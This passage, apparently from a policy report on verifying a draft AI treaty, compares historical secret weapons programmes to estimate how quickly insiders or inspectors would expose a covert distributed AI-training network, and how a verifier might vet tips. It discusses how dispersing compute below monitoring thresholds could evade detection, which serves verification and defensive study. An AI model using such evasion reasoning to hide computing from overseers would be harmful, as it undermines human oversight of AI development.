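Extra sites strained the programme. Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, explains that Iraq built Ash Sharqat in addition to Tarmiya so that one plant might survive if an enemy found and destroyed the other. Iraq originally planned to equip both at roughly the same time, but Tarmiya was already short of trained staff, and Ash Sharqat, far from any city, was short of housing. In early 1990, Iraq decided to finish Tarmiya first. Each plant needed its own specialists, unlike the small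 sites of a covert computing network.

### How quickly the staff grew

Most estimates of the programme's final size include the number 7,000, but they do not all count the same people. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Davis and Kay, who had both served as inspectors in Iraq, estimate 7,000 scientists and another 20,000 workers in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*. FAS's *Petrochemical Project 3 (PC-3)* (2000) counts about 7,000 people in total at Iraq's atomic energy commission and its weapons project. The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991) reports an estimate of 10,000 or more scientists, technicians and other workers.

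These sources may not be independent. Davis and Kay took their figures from testimony that Kay gave to the US Senate in October 1991, after only five months of inspections, and later writers may have repeated them. Reiter relies on Jafar's memoir and on an interview with Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi scientist whose credibility is disputed. Davis and Kay valued all the equipment and staff over ten years at $5–10 billion, so Reiter's $10 billion is probably also a ten-year total rather than a yearly budget.

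The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched for Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, gives less precise figures in *Nuclear*, a volume of its 2004 report. It puts the staff of the secret enrichment office at no more than several hundred in 1982 and that of the whole programme at several thousand in early 1991. The first figure is consistent with Reiter's 400. The second makes 7,000 plausible, though the number could have been lower, and it does not support the figure of 20,000 further workers.

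FAS estimates that the atomic energy commission had only about 2,000 people before Iraq formed the weapons project, which received its official name in January 1989. The next table is a reconstruction that assumes 300 staff in January 1982, steady growth to 2,000 by January 1989, and faster growth to 7,000 by January 1991. Inspectors seized payrolls in 1991, so a more exact count may be possible.

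| Year | Estimated average staff | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 420 | Secret enrichment office opens |
| 1983 | 660 | Work starts on larger enrichment machines |
| 1984 | 910 | Research on several methods continues |
| 1985 | 1,150 | Iraq begins planning a secret reactor |
| 1986 | 1,390 | First successful separation of uranium |
| 1987 | 1,640 | Iraq hires a Yugoslav firm to build Tarmiya |
| 1988 | 1,880 | Construction of Al Atheer begins |
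| 1989 | 3,250 | Weapons project expands |
| 1990 | 5,750 | Tarmiya's first machines start; Iraq invades Kuwait |

The total is about 17,000 person-years, a quarter of the 70,000 that an analyst would get by assuming 7,000 people worked for ten years. More than half of the total falls in the last two years.

Historians disagree about whether the strike delayed Iraq or spurred it on. Reiter argues that Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium, that inspectors and French technicians would have noticed any misuse, and that the attack strengthened Saddam's determination. Jeremy Tamsett argued that the strike set Iraq back years by forcing it to switch to enrichment, and that spreading the work over several sites made it harder to coordinate. Reiter replies that Tamsett gives no examples of this difficulty, although the trouble in staffing Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat seems to be one. Braut-Hegghammer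 (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, draws on newer Iraqi sources and finds that the attack had both effects, triggering a secret weapons programme that had not existed before but leaving Iraq with a slower and more difficult route to a bomb.

Both sides accept that the work moved from a reactor open to foreigners to sites closed to them. The strike explains the secrecy better than the size of the workforce. In the reconstruction above, the workforce grew fastest more than seven years after the attack. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq took serious steps to build up its nuclear infrastructure only as its war with Iran was ending in the late 1980s.

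### What outsiders knew before 1991

In a classified assessment, the US State Department's intelligence branch judged that the strike had set Iraq back only temporarily, and correctly predicted that Iraq would make a long effort to evade inspectors (The Independent, *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear*, 2021).

An even earlier clue came from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008) recounts how an Iraqi engineer went there in 1979 and asked about the construction of an unusual magnet. Andre Gsponer, a physicist at the laboratory, concluded that Iraq was planning electromagnetic enrichment. He named Iraq in a paper for a 1980 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty but could not get disarmament experts interested. He stopped discussing it in public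 after others warned him that doing so could be dangerous. He had correctly identified Iraq's main method twelve years before inspectors found the machines.

By 1990, few specialists doubted that Iraq wanted a bomb. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Program* (November 1990) described general agreement that Iraq could develop a sizeable nuclear force within a decade. The Iraq Survey Group confirms that outsiders already knew about the centrifuge work. They had missed the programme's size and its main method, electromagnetic enrichment. According to the New York Times, American analysts had discounted this method because it had been so slow and inefficient in the 1940s.

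Foreign purchases may explain why the centrifuges attracted more notice. Iraq depended on German engineers for its centrifuge designs and needed special steel and other export-controlled goods. Most of the parts for electromagnetic enrichment were ordinary industrial goods, and Iraq could make much of the equipment itself. Davis and Kay report that Iraq turned down a third method, gaseous diffusion, partly because it expected the necessary purchases to attract attention. Braut-Hegghammer adds in *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* that Saddam's son-in-law broke Saddam's rule against seeking sensitive help abroad. It is unclear how governments first learned of the centrifuges, but this pattern fits the earlier argument that an unusual import reveals more than ordinary local business does.

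But suspicious purchases did not lead anyone to the whole programme. Foreign companies sold Iraq machine tools with fittings designed for making centrifuges. According to a UN report quoted by Davis and Kay, some manufacturers may not have known who the final customer was, but the middlemen "certainly" did. A large order for the magnets' iron cores also went through because the foundry received only rough specifications, which hid the cores' purpose.

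The IAEA was poorly placed to notice any of this. Its inspectors went to Tuwaitha twice a year and visited areas that covered not much more than a quarter of the site (Thorne 1992, *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*). Iraqi scientists were testing enrichment machines elsewhere on the grounds. Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports that Israel complained about the many new buildings there, which alarmed staff who remembered the 1981 attack. But the IAEA's routine checks covered only nuclear material that Iraq had declared. The agency also had the right to demand special inspections, but it had never done so in any country. Davis and Kay found no record that any member of the treaty had asked for one in Iraq or supplied information to justify one. The agency's directors also had a policy of not working with intelligence services.

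The strike may have made outsiders less watchful. According to Reiter, Iraq encouraged the belief that Israel had destroyed its nuclear projects. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns more generally that such attacks can drive a programme underground and leave the attackers with a false sense of security.

### What the coalition bombed

When the US-led coalition began bombing Iraq in January 1991, its target list included only two nuclear sites, according to FAS. Inspectors later identified 16 main ones. If each of the 16 had an independent one-in-eight chance of being listed, the chance that at least one would be listed was 88 per cent. Planners could therefore easily have found one site without learning about most of the others.

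During the war, coalition aircraft hit many more sites, partly by luck. According to Davis and Kay, a pilot who had been diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building at Tarmiya. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hurrying to remove equipment from it. The coalition concluded that Tarmiya was important and destroyed it, along with the identical buildings at Ash Sharqat. Iraq had built the second plant in case it lost the first, but their resemblance apparently revealed it. The sites of a covert network would share this weakness if an investigator could recognise their common design.

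The two centrifuge sites, Rashdiya and Al Furat, were less distinctive, and the coalition neither found nor attacked them. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991), the Pentagon said it had mistaken Al Furat for a general industrial plant.

### How inspectors uncovered the programme

After the war, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear weapons work, and gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. Iraq at first denied having any material that could be used in a bomb. The first team arrived on 14 May 1991 and found that the Iraqis had stripped the damaged buildings, burned records and scattered rubble to hide what they had been doing. But at Tarmiya, which Iraq said was a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed an electricity supply far too large for such a factory.

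While the inspectors were still in Iraq, an Iraqi engineer fled and said he had worked on a huge electromagnetic enrichment project. Reconnaissance photographs soon showed workers near Tuwaitha digging up large metal discs and taking them away. Veterans of the American wartime bomb project studied the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya. From these clues, the inspectors learned what to look for and roughly where to find it.

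Inspectors still needed proof, and Iraq kept moving the equipment before they could reach it. On 28 June, inspectors arrived without warning at a military base, where guards refused to let them in. Two of them climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back gate. Others chased it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with enrichment equipment. On 7 July, less than eight weeks after the first inspection, Iraq declared its enrichment work under threat of further sanctions.

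Iraq had removed almost all the papers from its research and production sites. But in September, according to the New York Times, a defector told investigators which office building in Baghdad held nuclear records, and even which room. The building was across the street from hotels that inspection teams had been using for months. Records seized in Baghdad that month proved that Iraq was enriching uranium to develop a bomb, and in October Iraq admitted it was developing one.

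A 16-chip site is more like a room in an ordinary office building than like Tarmiya. Inspectors had walked past one such room and learned what it contained only after somebody told them where to look. At Tarmiya, they could tell from the power supply that something was wrong before they heard the engineer's account.

Even with unlimited access, inspectors did not find everything. In August 1995, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. As Albright explains, inspectors then learned that Iraq had started a crash programme in August 1990 to build one bomb from the uranium fuel of its research reactors. Iraq had kept this effort secret for five years, four of them under inspection. After the defection, it handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents.

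### Testing the leak rates

If no insider exposed the programme between 1981 and 1991, the number of person-years sets an upper limit on the leak rate. The table below uses Grimes's PRISM and FBI rates of 4.09 and 245 per million, with four ways of counting the people who might have talked. The final column gives the leak rate at which the chance of no leak falls to 5 per cent. Higher rates would be hard to reconcile with ten years without a leak.

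| People counted | Person-years | Expected leaks, PRISM rate | Expected leaks, FBI rate | Highest plausible leak rate, per million per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27,000 for ten years | 270,000 | 1.1 | 66 | 11 |
| 7,000 for ten years | 70,000 | 0.3 | 17 | 43 |
| Staff growing from 300 to 7,000 | 17,000 | 0.07 | 4.2 | 176 |
| 300 key people for nine years | 2,700 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 1,110 |

At the FBI rate, the chance of no leaks from 7,000 people over ten years would be about one in 28 million. Allowing for the slow growth in staff raises that chance to about 1.5 per cent, which is still strong evidence against the FBI rate. The last row counts only the key individuals, who Albright thinks probably numbered a few hundred. If nobody else knew enough to expose the programme, the chance of no leaks at the FBI rate would be slightly better than even.

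The number of staff who knew the programme's purpose probably lies somewhere between 300 key people and the entire workforce. A scientist who worked on enrichment at Tuwaitha for years almost certainly knew, but a bricklayer at Ash Sharqat or a worker in a parts factory may not have. Davis and Kay's estimate of 20,000 workers is therefore a poor measure of how many people knew, which makes the table's top row the least useful.

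The PRISM rate is compatible with every row, since even 27,000 people would have had about a one-in-three chance of keeping quiet for ten years. We therefore cannot tell from Iraq's case whether the true rate was 4 per million or 100. The case is strong evidence against the high rate of 5,000 per million suggested earlier, at least for a state of this kind, because at that rate even 300 people would have produced 13 or 14 leaks in nine years.

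These limits can also be applied to a covert network. With local crews, Rahman's largest network of 4,706 sites might have 381 aware staff, or 762 person-years over two years, which is less than a twentieth of the Iraqi total. The chance that an insider would expose the network is at most 13 per cent at 176 leaks per million person-years, and at most 57 per cent at 1,110 per million. Iraq's long silence is therefore consistent with a low risk for the network, but does not rule out a fairly high one.

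### Were there leaks that nobody acted on?

The calculation assumes that no insider spoke out before 1991, but the public record shows only that no insider's report led to public exposure. An Iraqi scientist might have told a foreign intelligence service that kept the report secret or did not believe it.

Governments might well have disbelieved an accurate leak. Davis and Kay recall that some experts found it hard to accept that Iraq had relied so heavily on electromagnetic enrichment, even after inspectors had begun to uncover it. An agent who described the magnets in 1988 would have been reporting a method that analysts had already ruled out. If governments believed only one accurate report in ten, the true leak rate could have been ten times the limits in the table. The test limits the rate at which leaks exposed the programme, which the main formula needs, but it puts a much weaker limit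 on how often people talked.

Gsponer's correct warning failed, but it should not count as a leak, because he was an outsider drawing conclusions from one engineer's questions before the programme had properly begun. The foreigners who helped Iraq are a better reason to doubt the count. A Yugoslav firm built Tarmiya, and German engineers supplied centrifuge designs. The Germans must have known roughly what they were helping to build, and they lived outside Saddam's control. Adding such people would increase the number of person-years and so lower the plausible leak rate. But those who had broken the law or made money from the work had good reason to keep quiet.

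Erkman and colleagues suspect that Western governments knew about the programme and let it continue because it was useful to them. Davis and Kay suggest instead that the United States and the IAEA may have been less inclined to look closely, because the United States favoured Iraq in its war with Iran and the IAEA resented Israel's attack on Osirak. This second explanation is more convincing, because a coalition that knew about the whole programme would probably have had more than two nuclear sites on its target list when it went to war.

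Programme staff became more willing to talk soon after Iraq lost the war. According to the New York Times, at least three officials with detailed knowledge of the programme fled to allied intelligence agencies in the seven months after the fighting stopped. Among 7,000 staff, that is about 750 per million per year, more than four times the limit of 176 for the years before the war. If only the 300 key people could have provided such detail, the rate was about 1.7 per cent a year.

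Three cases are too few for an exact rate, and defectors are easier to count than people who pass on information without leaving the country. Still, the increase fits the earlier argument that one event can change the behaviour of all the staff at once. The regime had just suffered a crushing defeat, and foreign governments were eager to hear from Iraqi scientists. An analyst who estimated the leak rate from the quiet years would have expected far fewer defectors in 1991.

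### Where the comparison breaks down

Iraq dispersed its nuclear programme mainly to protect it from bombing. It needed some plants to survive an attack and could tolerate an enemy knowing about others, so it had no reason to use hundreds of sites. The operators of a covert computing network would disperse it to keep each site below the monitoring threshold, and they would want every site to go unnoticed. Iraq's experience therefore cannot show whether the risk of exposure rises in proportion to the number of sites when there are hundreds of them.

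Most of Iraq's main sites were also large and specialised. Tarmiya covered 800,000 square metres and had a 175-megawatt electricity substation. By Parshall's figures, Rahman's 4,706 sites would together draw about 122 megawatts. If outsiders could misunderstand a plant as large as Tarmiya, they could certainly overlook a room with two servers. But losing Tarmiya would have crippled Iraq's enrichment programme, whereas a computing network could keep running after losing many of its sites.

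Technicians who ran enrichment machines could also often work out what they were for, because such machines have few other uses. A technician who repairs two servers in a rented room can't infer their purpose from the equipment. Iraq's programme therefore probably had a larger share of staff who knew its purpose than a computing network would, which is another reason not to apply its total headcount directly to such a network.

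Fear kept many people quiet. Saddam imprisoned Jafar in 1979 on suspicion of working with the opposition and released him only after the Osirak strike. Albright and Hamza write in *Iraq's Reconstitution of Its Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998) that the regime kept its scientific teams together after the war "by force and intimidation". Hamza withdrew from a plan to set up a secret company in Jordan because the government would not let his family go with him. The last two examples date from 1991 or later, but the regime was at least as harsh in the 1980s. Iraq's secrecy is therefore weak evidence of how well a company in an open society could keep its staff quiet.

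The verifier would also be better placed to expose a hidden programme than the IAEA was in the 1980s, when it checked only what Iraq had declared. Under the draft AI treaty, the verifier could use challenge inspections and would be searching from the outset, and nobody would have to be persuaded that distributed training was possible. A similar programme under such a treaty would therefore probably be exposed sooner than Iraq's, which stayed secret for ten years.

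Iraq did not finish a bomb in ten years, and technical failures held it back more than inspectors did. Tarmiya was meant to have 90 enrichment machines but had only eight when the war began, and in their best month these produced at about 5 per cent of their intended rate. If an AI programme can finish in two years, a verifier cannot count on similar delays to give people more time to reveal it.

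### What changed for inspectors

Inspectors in Iraq gained powers in 1991 that the IAEA had not previously used. They received intelligence from UN member states, arrived without notice and could search places that Iraq had never declared. Davis and Kay believe that their visit of 28 June was the first surprise inspection in the history of international inspections. All earlier attempts to find the equipment had failed, and Iraq had at least six hours' warning of each.

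The Security Council later approved long-term monitoring, which combined regular checks of declared activities with searches for secret ones. Albright calls it the most stringent nuclear inspection system ever created. The monitoring ended in December 1998, when the inspectors left Iraq.

The IAEA also changed its rules for other countries. In 1997, its governing board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement under which states give inspectors more information and access to more places, including some where they have declared no nuclear material. States can choose whether to accept it. The IAEA can still demand a special inspection, but Iraq's case shows that this power is of little use unless a government supplies evidence and the agency is willing to act. The right to demand challenge inspections in the draft AI treaty would depend on the same two conditions.

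The stronger monitoring system still had limits. Albright notes that its designers meant it to catch an attempt to obtain bomb material before Iraq could finish a weapon. They did not expect it to find theoretical studies, small laboratory experiments or a single test centrifuge. A room with sixteen chips is much closer in size and appearance to a small laboratory than to Tarmiya.

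## Other secret weapons programmes: did more sites mean earlier exposure?

Governments other than Iraq's have hidden weapons programmes at anywhere from one site to several dozen. Comparing these programmes gives little sign that more sites led to earlier exposure. Western governments took about 16 years to learn of a Soviet biological weapons programme with some 40 sites, while Israel and the United States took about six years to identify a single reactor in Syria.

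### Six programmes compared

In the table below, a foreign government "knew" once it had credible evidence of the programme or plant. Most dates are approximate, because intelligence agencies rarely reveal when they first learned something. Iran has two rows because its two secret enrichment plants came to light separately.

| Programme and start | Main sites | Staff | Years until a foreign government knew | Years until the public knew | What gave it away |
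|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (US), 1942 | 3 large, dozens smaller | 129,000 at peak | About 1 | 3 | Soviet spies; for the public, the bombing of Hiroshima |
| Biopreparat (Soviet Union), 1973 | About 40 | Over 30,000 | 16 | 19 | A defector; later, the government's admission |
| South Africa's bomb, 1974 | About 4 | About 1,000 over its lifetime | 3 | 3 (suspicion), 19 (confirmation) | Satellite photographs; later, the government's announcement |
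| Libya's centrifuges, 1995 | Several | Unknown, probably small | About 5 | 8 | Informants among its suppliers |
| Iran's Natanz plant, 2000 | 1 | Unknown | 2 or less | 2 | An exiled opposition group |
| Syria's reactor at Al Kibar, 2001 | 1 | Unknown | About 6 | 7 | Photographs from inside the building |
| Iran's Fordow plant, 2006 | 1 | Unknown | 3 or less | 3 | Foreign intelligence |

The choice of starting date can greatly change these figures. Natanz became public about two years after construction began, but Iran had been working on centrifuges since 1985, so the programme behind the plant had stayed out of public view for 17 years.

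### Two huge programmes with very different results

The Manhattan Project and Biopreparat both had dozens of sites and tens of thousands of staff. The Soviet Union knew of the American project almost from the start, but Western governments had no detailed account of Biopreparat until 1989. The number of sites cannot explain that difference.

At least five people inside the Manhattan Project passed secrets to the Soviet Union. The best known is Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team. But Germany and Japan, the countries the project's leaders most wanted to hide it from, never learned how big it was. A secret's safety therefore depends partly on who is looking for it and whom the staff sympathise with.

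Careless talk was far more common than spying. The Army's history of the project records more than 1,500 investigations of loose talk. In March 1944, a *Cleveland Press* columnist described a secret city in New Mexico run by Robert Oppenheimer and guessed at what the scientists there were making, but the story did not expose the bomb.

If the project took roughly 200,000 person-years, five spies works out to 25 per million people per year, and 1,500 cases of loose talk works out to about 7,500. These rates count everyone who worked on the project, and most of them did not know its purpose. If one in ten knew, there were about 250 spies per million people who knew per year, which happens to match the middle leak rate suggested earlier.

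Biopreparat was a network of laboratories and factories that made vaccines and medicines openly and developed germ weapons in secret, in breach of a treaty the Soviet Union had signed in 1972. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a business trip to Paris. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account of the weapons work. President Boris Yeltsin admitted that year that the Soviet Union had kept a biological weapons programme.

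If Biopreparat employed an average of 15,000 people over those 16 years, one defector in 240,000 person-years is a rate of about 4 per million person-years, a sixth of the Manhattan Project's rate of spying. A single defection is weak evidence for any rate, and Western agencies may have had earlier informants they have never acknowledged. But a lower rate would be unsurprising, since few Soviet scientists could travel abroad.

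An earlier warning came in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which several respected American scientists found plausible until researchers could visit the city in 1992. The laboratory belonged to the army, not Biopreparat, so the accident did not reveal the larger network. But a visit at the time might have started an investigation ten years before Pasechnik defected.

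### How small programmes came to light

South Africa's nuclear weapons programme had only a handful of sites, and one of them exposed it. In August 1977, a Soviet satellite photographed a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. Moscow told Washington, which confirmed the finding with its own photographs. South Africa denied that it wanted a bomb and abandoned the test. It then built six bombs, dismantled them, and kept the details secret until President F. W. de Klerk announced in March 1993 what it had done. The photographs showed outsiders that the programme existed but did not lead them to the workshops near Pretoria where South Africa made the weapons.

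Syria's nuclear programme had one main site, at Al Kibar, although inspectors later asked about three others that might have supported it. American analysts had seen the building there in satellite images but could not tell what it was for. According to press accounts, Israeli agents found out by copying photographs of the interior from a Syrian official's computer. Israel destroyed the building in September 2007. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that it was very likely a reactor, which Syria's government denied. Having so few sites did not keep the programme secret, because one official's files were enough to identify the building.

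Libya bought most of its enrichment equipment from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. British and American intelligence recruited informants in the network, and by 2000 they suspected that Libya was a customer. In October 2003 they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts diverted to an Italian port, and Libya gave up the programme that December. Because the informants worked for the supplier, the number of buildings Libya used didn't affect its exposure, as in the earlier calculation for shared suppliers.

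### Iran's secret plants before 2025

In August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group in exile, named Natanz as a secret nuclear site at a press conference in Washington. It is unclear whether the group's information came from its own contacts or from a foreign intelligence service. Inspectors visited in February 2003 and found an enrichment plant under construction.

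Iran later built a much smaller plant inside a mountain at Fordow. It told the IAEA about the plant on 21 September 2009, and four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that they already knew about it. American officials said they had been watching the site for years and that Iran had confessed because it realised they were watching. Adding a site gave foreign intelligence agencies something more to find, but they were also looking much harder after Natanz was exposed.

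### Iran since the 2025 strikes

Israel bombed Iran's nuclear facilities from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. By November 2026, inspectors had still not returned to any of the bombed facilities, and nobody had publicly confirmed that Iran was enriching uranium at a new site. Most of what outsiders know is about three places.

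Iran itself disclosed the first, an enrichment plant at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began before they could. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnels under Isfahan, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) also places it there. Iran has since told the agency that the plant was attacked, but inspectors cannot check this. Outsiders can therefore know that a site exists and still be unable to find it for 17 months.

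Iran also announced the second place itself. After an explosion wrecked a centrifuge workshop at Natanz in 2020, it said it would build a replacement underground nearby, at a site that Western analysts call Pickaxe Mountain. Israeli intelligence alleges that Iran moved thousands of centrifuges there after the 2025 war, according to Edelson's *Israel believes Iran moved thousands of centrifuges to deeply buried mountain tunnels* (2026). David Albright, who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, thinks this is likely. CSIS, a Washington research centre, examined six years of radar and photographic images for *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026). Its researchers found more traffic on the site's roads in 2026 than ever before, but they could neither confirm nor refute the Israeli claim. They doubted that the site could enrich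 uranium yet, because construction was continuing and they saw only construction vehicles.

The third place is a tunnel complex near Behjatabad, midway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain. Cook (2026), in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*, reports that Albright's institute identified it from satellite images in November 2026. Building work had been visible since December 2025, and the finished site should cover about 19 square miles. One analyst said it could be a missile base but it was too early to tell, and the institute says it cannot rule out a nuclear purpose. Governments may have noticed it sooner, but work on such a large site went almost a year without public notice.

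Inspectors have also lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. In June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, which could be enough for ten bombs if enriched further, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to the agency's board, states that inspectors can no longer give the stockpile's size, composition or location. In February 2026 the agency saw images of vehicles regularly using the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of this uranium, but the images could not show whether the vehicles carried any. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused.

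Inspectors had begun to lose information about Iran's programme before the war. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which had given inspectors wider access. It also stopped following a rule that requires a state to report a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. The older version of the rule requires a report only about 180 days before nuclear material arrives. Satellites can show new tunnels, but inspectors have no early declaration to compare them with.

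The war has made the problem worse. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again from 28 February 2026. In March the IAEA saw damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy water plant, although The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports no major strikes on nuclear sites since 2025. Iran argues that it cannot readmit inspectors while the United States threatens further attacks, because their findings might be used to choose targets. It makes the same complaint about an American reward for information on its nuclear programme, which The Jerusalem Post's *US offers reward of up to $20 million for information* says covers possible relocation. The United States, Britain, France and Germany call this stonewalling and say that nothing technical prevents inspections. The strikes destroyed known plants, and for a long time afterwards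 inspectors knew much less about the rest.

### What explains the differences

How hard other countries look seems to matter more than the number of sites. Soviet intelligence made the American bomb project a priority, and Israel watched Syria and Iran closely. By contrast, the treaty that banned Biopreparat's work had no inspectors.

Foreign suppliers also help explain the results. Libya and Iran bought from the Khan network, and Syria had help from North Korea, so each relied on people it did not control. Biopreparat could get most of what it needed within the Soviet Union. However, dependence on foreign suppliers does not guarantee early exposure. Iran first bought centrifuge designs and parts in 1987, 15 years before Natanz became public.

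Freedom to travel is a less consistent explanation. Fuchs could move between countries and Pasechnik needed a trip to Paris to escape, but South Africa's nuclear scientists could travel too, and none is known to have exposed the programme. Their silence is not very surprising, because the group was small. If 300 people worked on the bomb for 15 years, and each exposed it at the FBI leak rate of 245 per million per year, there would be about a one in three chance that none of them did.

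Exposure also depended on whether anyone believed the first report. The Soviet warning about the Kalahari test site came from a rival government with an obvious motive to embarrass South Africa, but American satellites could check it within days. Inspectors could check the report about Natanz by visiting the site. Nobody could check the story of the contaminated meat in Sverdlovsk until the Soviet Union had collapsed, and nobody outside governments can check the Israeli claim about Pickaxe Mountain now.

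The cases still give some support to the idea that more sites add risk. The Kalahari test site exposed South Africa's programme, and Fordow gave Iran's opponents a second plant to find. Biopreparat's 40 sites also needed many directors, each of whom knew enough to expose the programme by defecting, as Pasechnik did. But the comparison is too crude to measure the size of this effect, because the cases differ in every input to the exposure formula. The programmes with the most sites also had the most staff, the richest governments and the best security services.

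### The programmes missing from the table

Any comparison of known programmes leaves out those that remain secret, and this gap could reverse the apparent effect of having more sites. Suppose ten states each run a programme at one site, and outsiders find two of them after five years and never find the other eight. Ten other states each run a programme at 40 sites, and outsiders find all ten after 15 years. A table of known cases would show the single-site programmes being exposed three times as fast, even though outsiders found only two of them and found all ten of the larger programmes.

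South Africa shows how easily the record of secret weapons programmes can be incomplete. By 1993 it had dismantled its bombs and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If de Klerk had not disclosed the programme that year, historians might still list South Africa as a country that once prepared a test and then gave up. A covert AI programme that finished its run and dispersed its chips could disappear from the record in the same way.

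### Which cases resemble small computing sites

None of the six is a close match. The Manhattan Project's factories, the Syrian reactor and Iran's two enrichment plants differ from a small computing site in the same ways as Iraq's Tarmiya plant did.

Biopreparat is the closest match to a secret computing network in its number of sites and in how much its lawful work looked like its forbidden work. But it had about 750 people per site, compared with one or two for a computing network, so its exposure by a senior insider is better evidence about a network's core staff than about its landlords and technicians. South Africa's programme, with a few hundred staff, was closer in size to that core. Libya's is the best guide to a programme that has to buy its chips abroad.

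Workshops that make and test centrifuge parts are the closest physical comparison, and they can fit into ordinary industrial buildings. By 2002 Iran had secretly tested centrifuges in a Tehran workshop that passed as a clock factory. Inspectors lost access to Iran's declared workshops in February 2021, and more than five years later the IAEA could not give any figure for how many centrifuges Iran had or confirm whether it was still making them.

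## Turning a tip into proof, and making tips more likely

A report about a covert computing network would be much harder to check than the one about Natanz. Suppose a technician reports that their employer keeps AI chips in 40 rented rooms in different towns. The verifier has to judge the technician's credibility, look for confirmation from other sources, get inspectors into at least one room, and then show that the machines there are working with machines in the others.

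### Judging the source

The verifier would first ask how the technician knows. Someone who repairs the servers can describe rooms, equipment and addresses, but has probably never seen what the machines compute. Even an honest technician who said "They are training a forbidden model" would be guessing, whereas an engineer in the core team could know it directly. The verifier should therefore separate what the source saw from what the source concluded. Three correct addresses would show that the technician has been to the rooms, but not that the technician is right about their purpose.

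Baker and colleagues suggest ways to confirm that people hold the jobs they claim, such as looking at their publications and social media and testing whether they know what someone in that job would know. The checks are meant to catch impostors whom a violator sends to meet inspectors, but they would also work on a stranger who offers a tip. A grudge against the employer is no reason to dismiss a report, since many genuine whistleblowers have one. A source who hopes for money or asylum may exaggerate, so the details of their report need more careful checking.

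Lie detectors are unlikely to settle whether a hidden programme exists. Scher notes that the CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all staff, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable. Scher suggests that even a weak signal from a test could prompt further investigation. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing better lie detection because governments could abuse it.

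### Why most reports would be false

If violations are rare, false reports will outnumber true ones even when most people are honest. Suppose ten countries each produce 100 mistaken or malicious reports a year. One of the ten has a covert network, and three of its staff report it. The verifier receives 1,003 reports, of which three are true.

Suppose 80 per cent of true reports pass a verifier's check, but only 5 per cent of false ones do. The table shows the reports left after one, two and three such checks, if each check can catch errors that the others miss.

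| Checks passed | False reports left | True reports left | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 3 | 0.3% |
| One | 50 | 2.4 | 5% |
| Two | 2.5 | 1.9 | 43% |
| Three | 0.1 | 1.5 | 92% |

A single check makes the inspectors' workload manageable, because it leaves only about five false reports per country and the draft treaty allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year. But a verifier who made a public accusation at that stage would be wrong 19 times out of 20.

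Three checks also discard about half of the true reports. With three informants, the chance that at least one report passes all three checks is still 88 per cent, but with only one informant it falls to 51 per cent.

The table assumes that the checks are independent. If the second check relies on the same source as the first, or on someone who heard the story from that source, a lie that passes the first check will also pass the second. The verifier would then think the third row of the table applied when it was still the second.

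### Curveball

American intelligence made this mistake before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, code-named Curveball, was an Iraqi engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in laboratories mounted on lorries. The Germans passed on about 100 reports of what he said but would not let American intelligence officers question him. Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, presented the story to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003, six weeks before the invasion. Nobody ever found the laboratories. The CIA withdrew the reports in 2004, and in 2011 al-Janabi told the Guardian that he had made the story up.

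A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the American assessment of the mobile laboratories had rested almost entirely on him. A few other sources had seemed to confirm the assessment, but the Pentagon's intelligence agency had already identified one of them as a fabricator. Analysts kept using that source's report because nobody had attached the warning to it.

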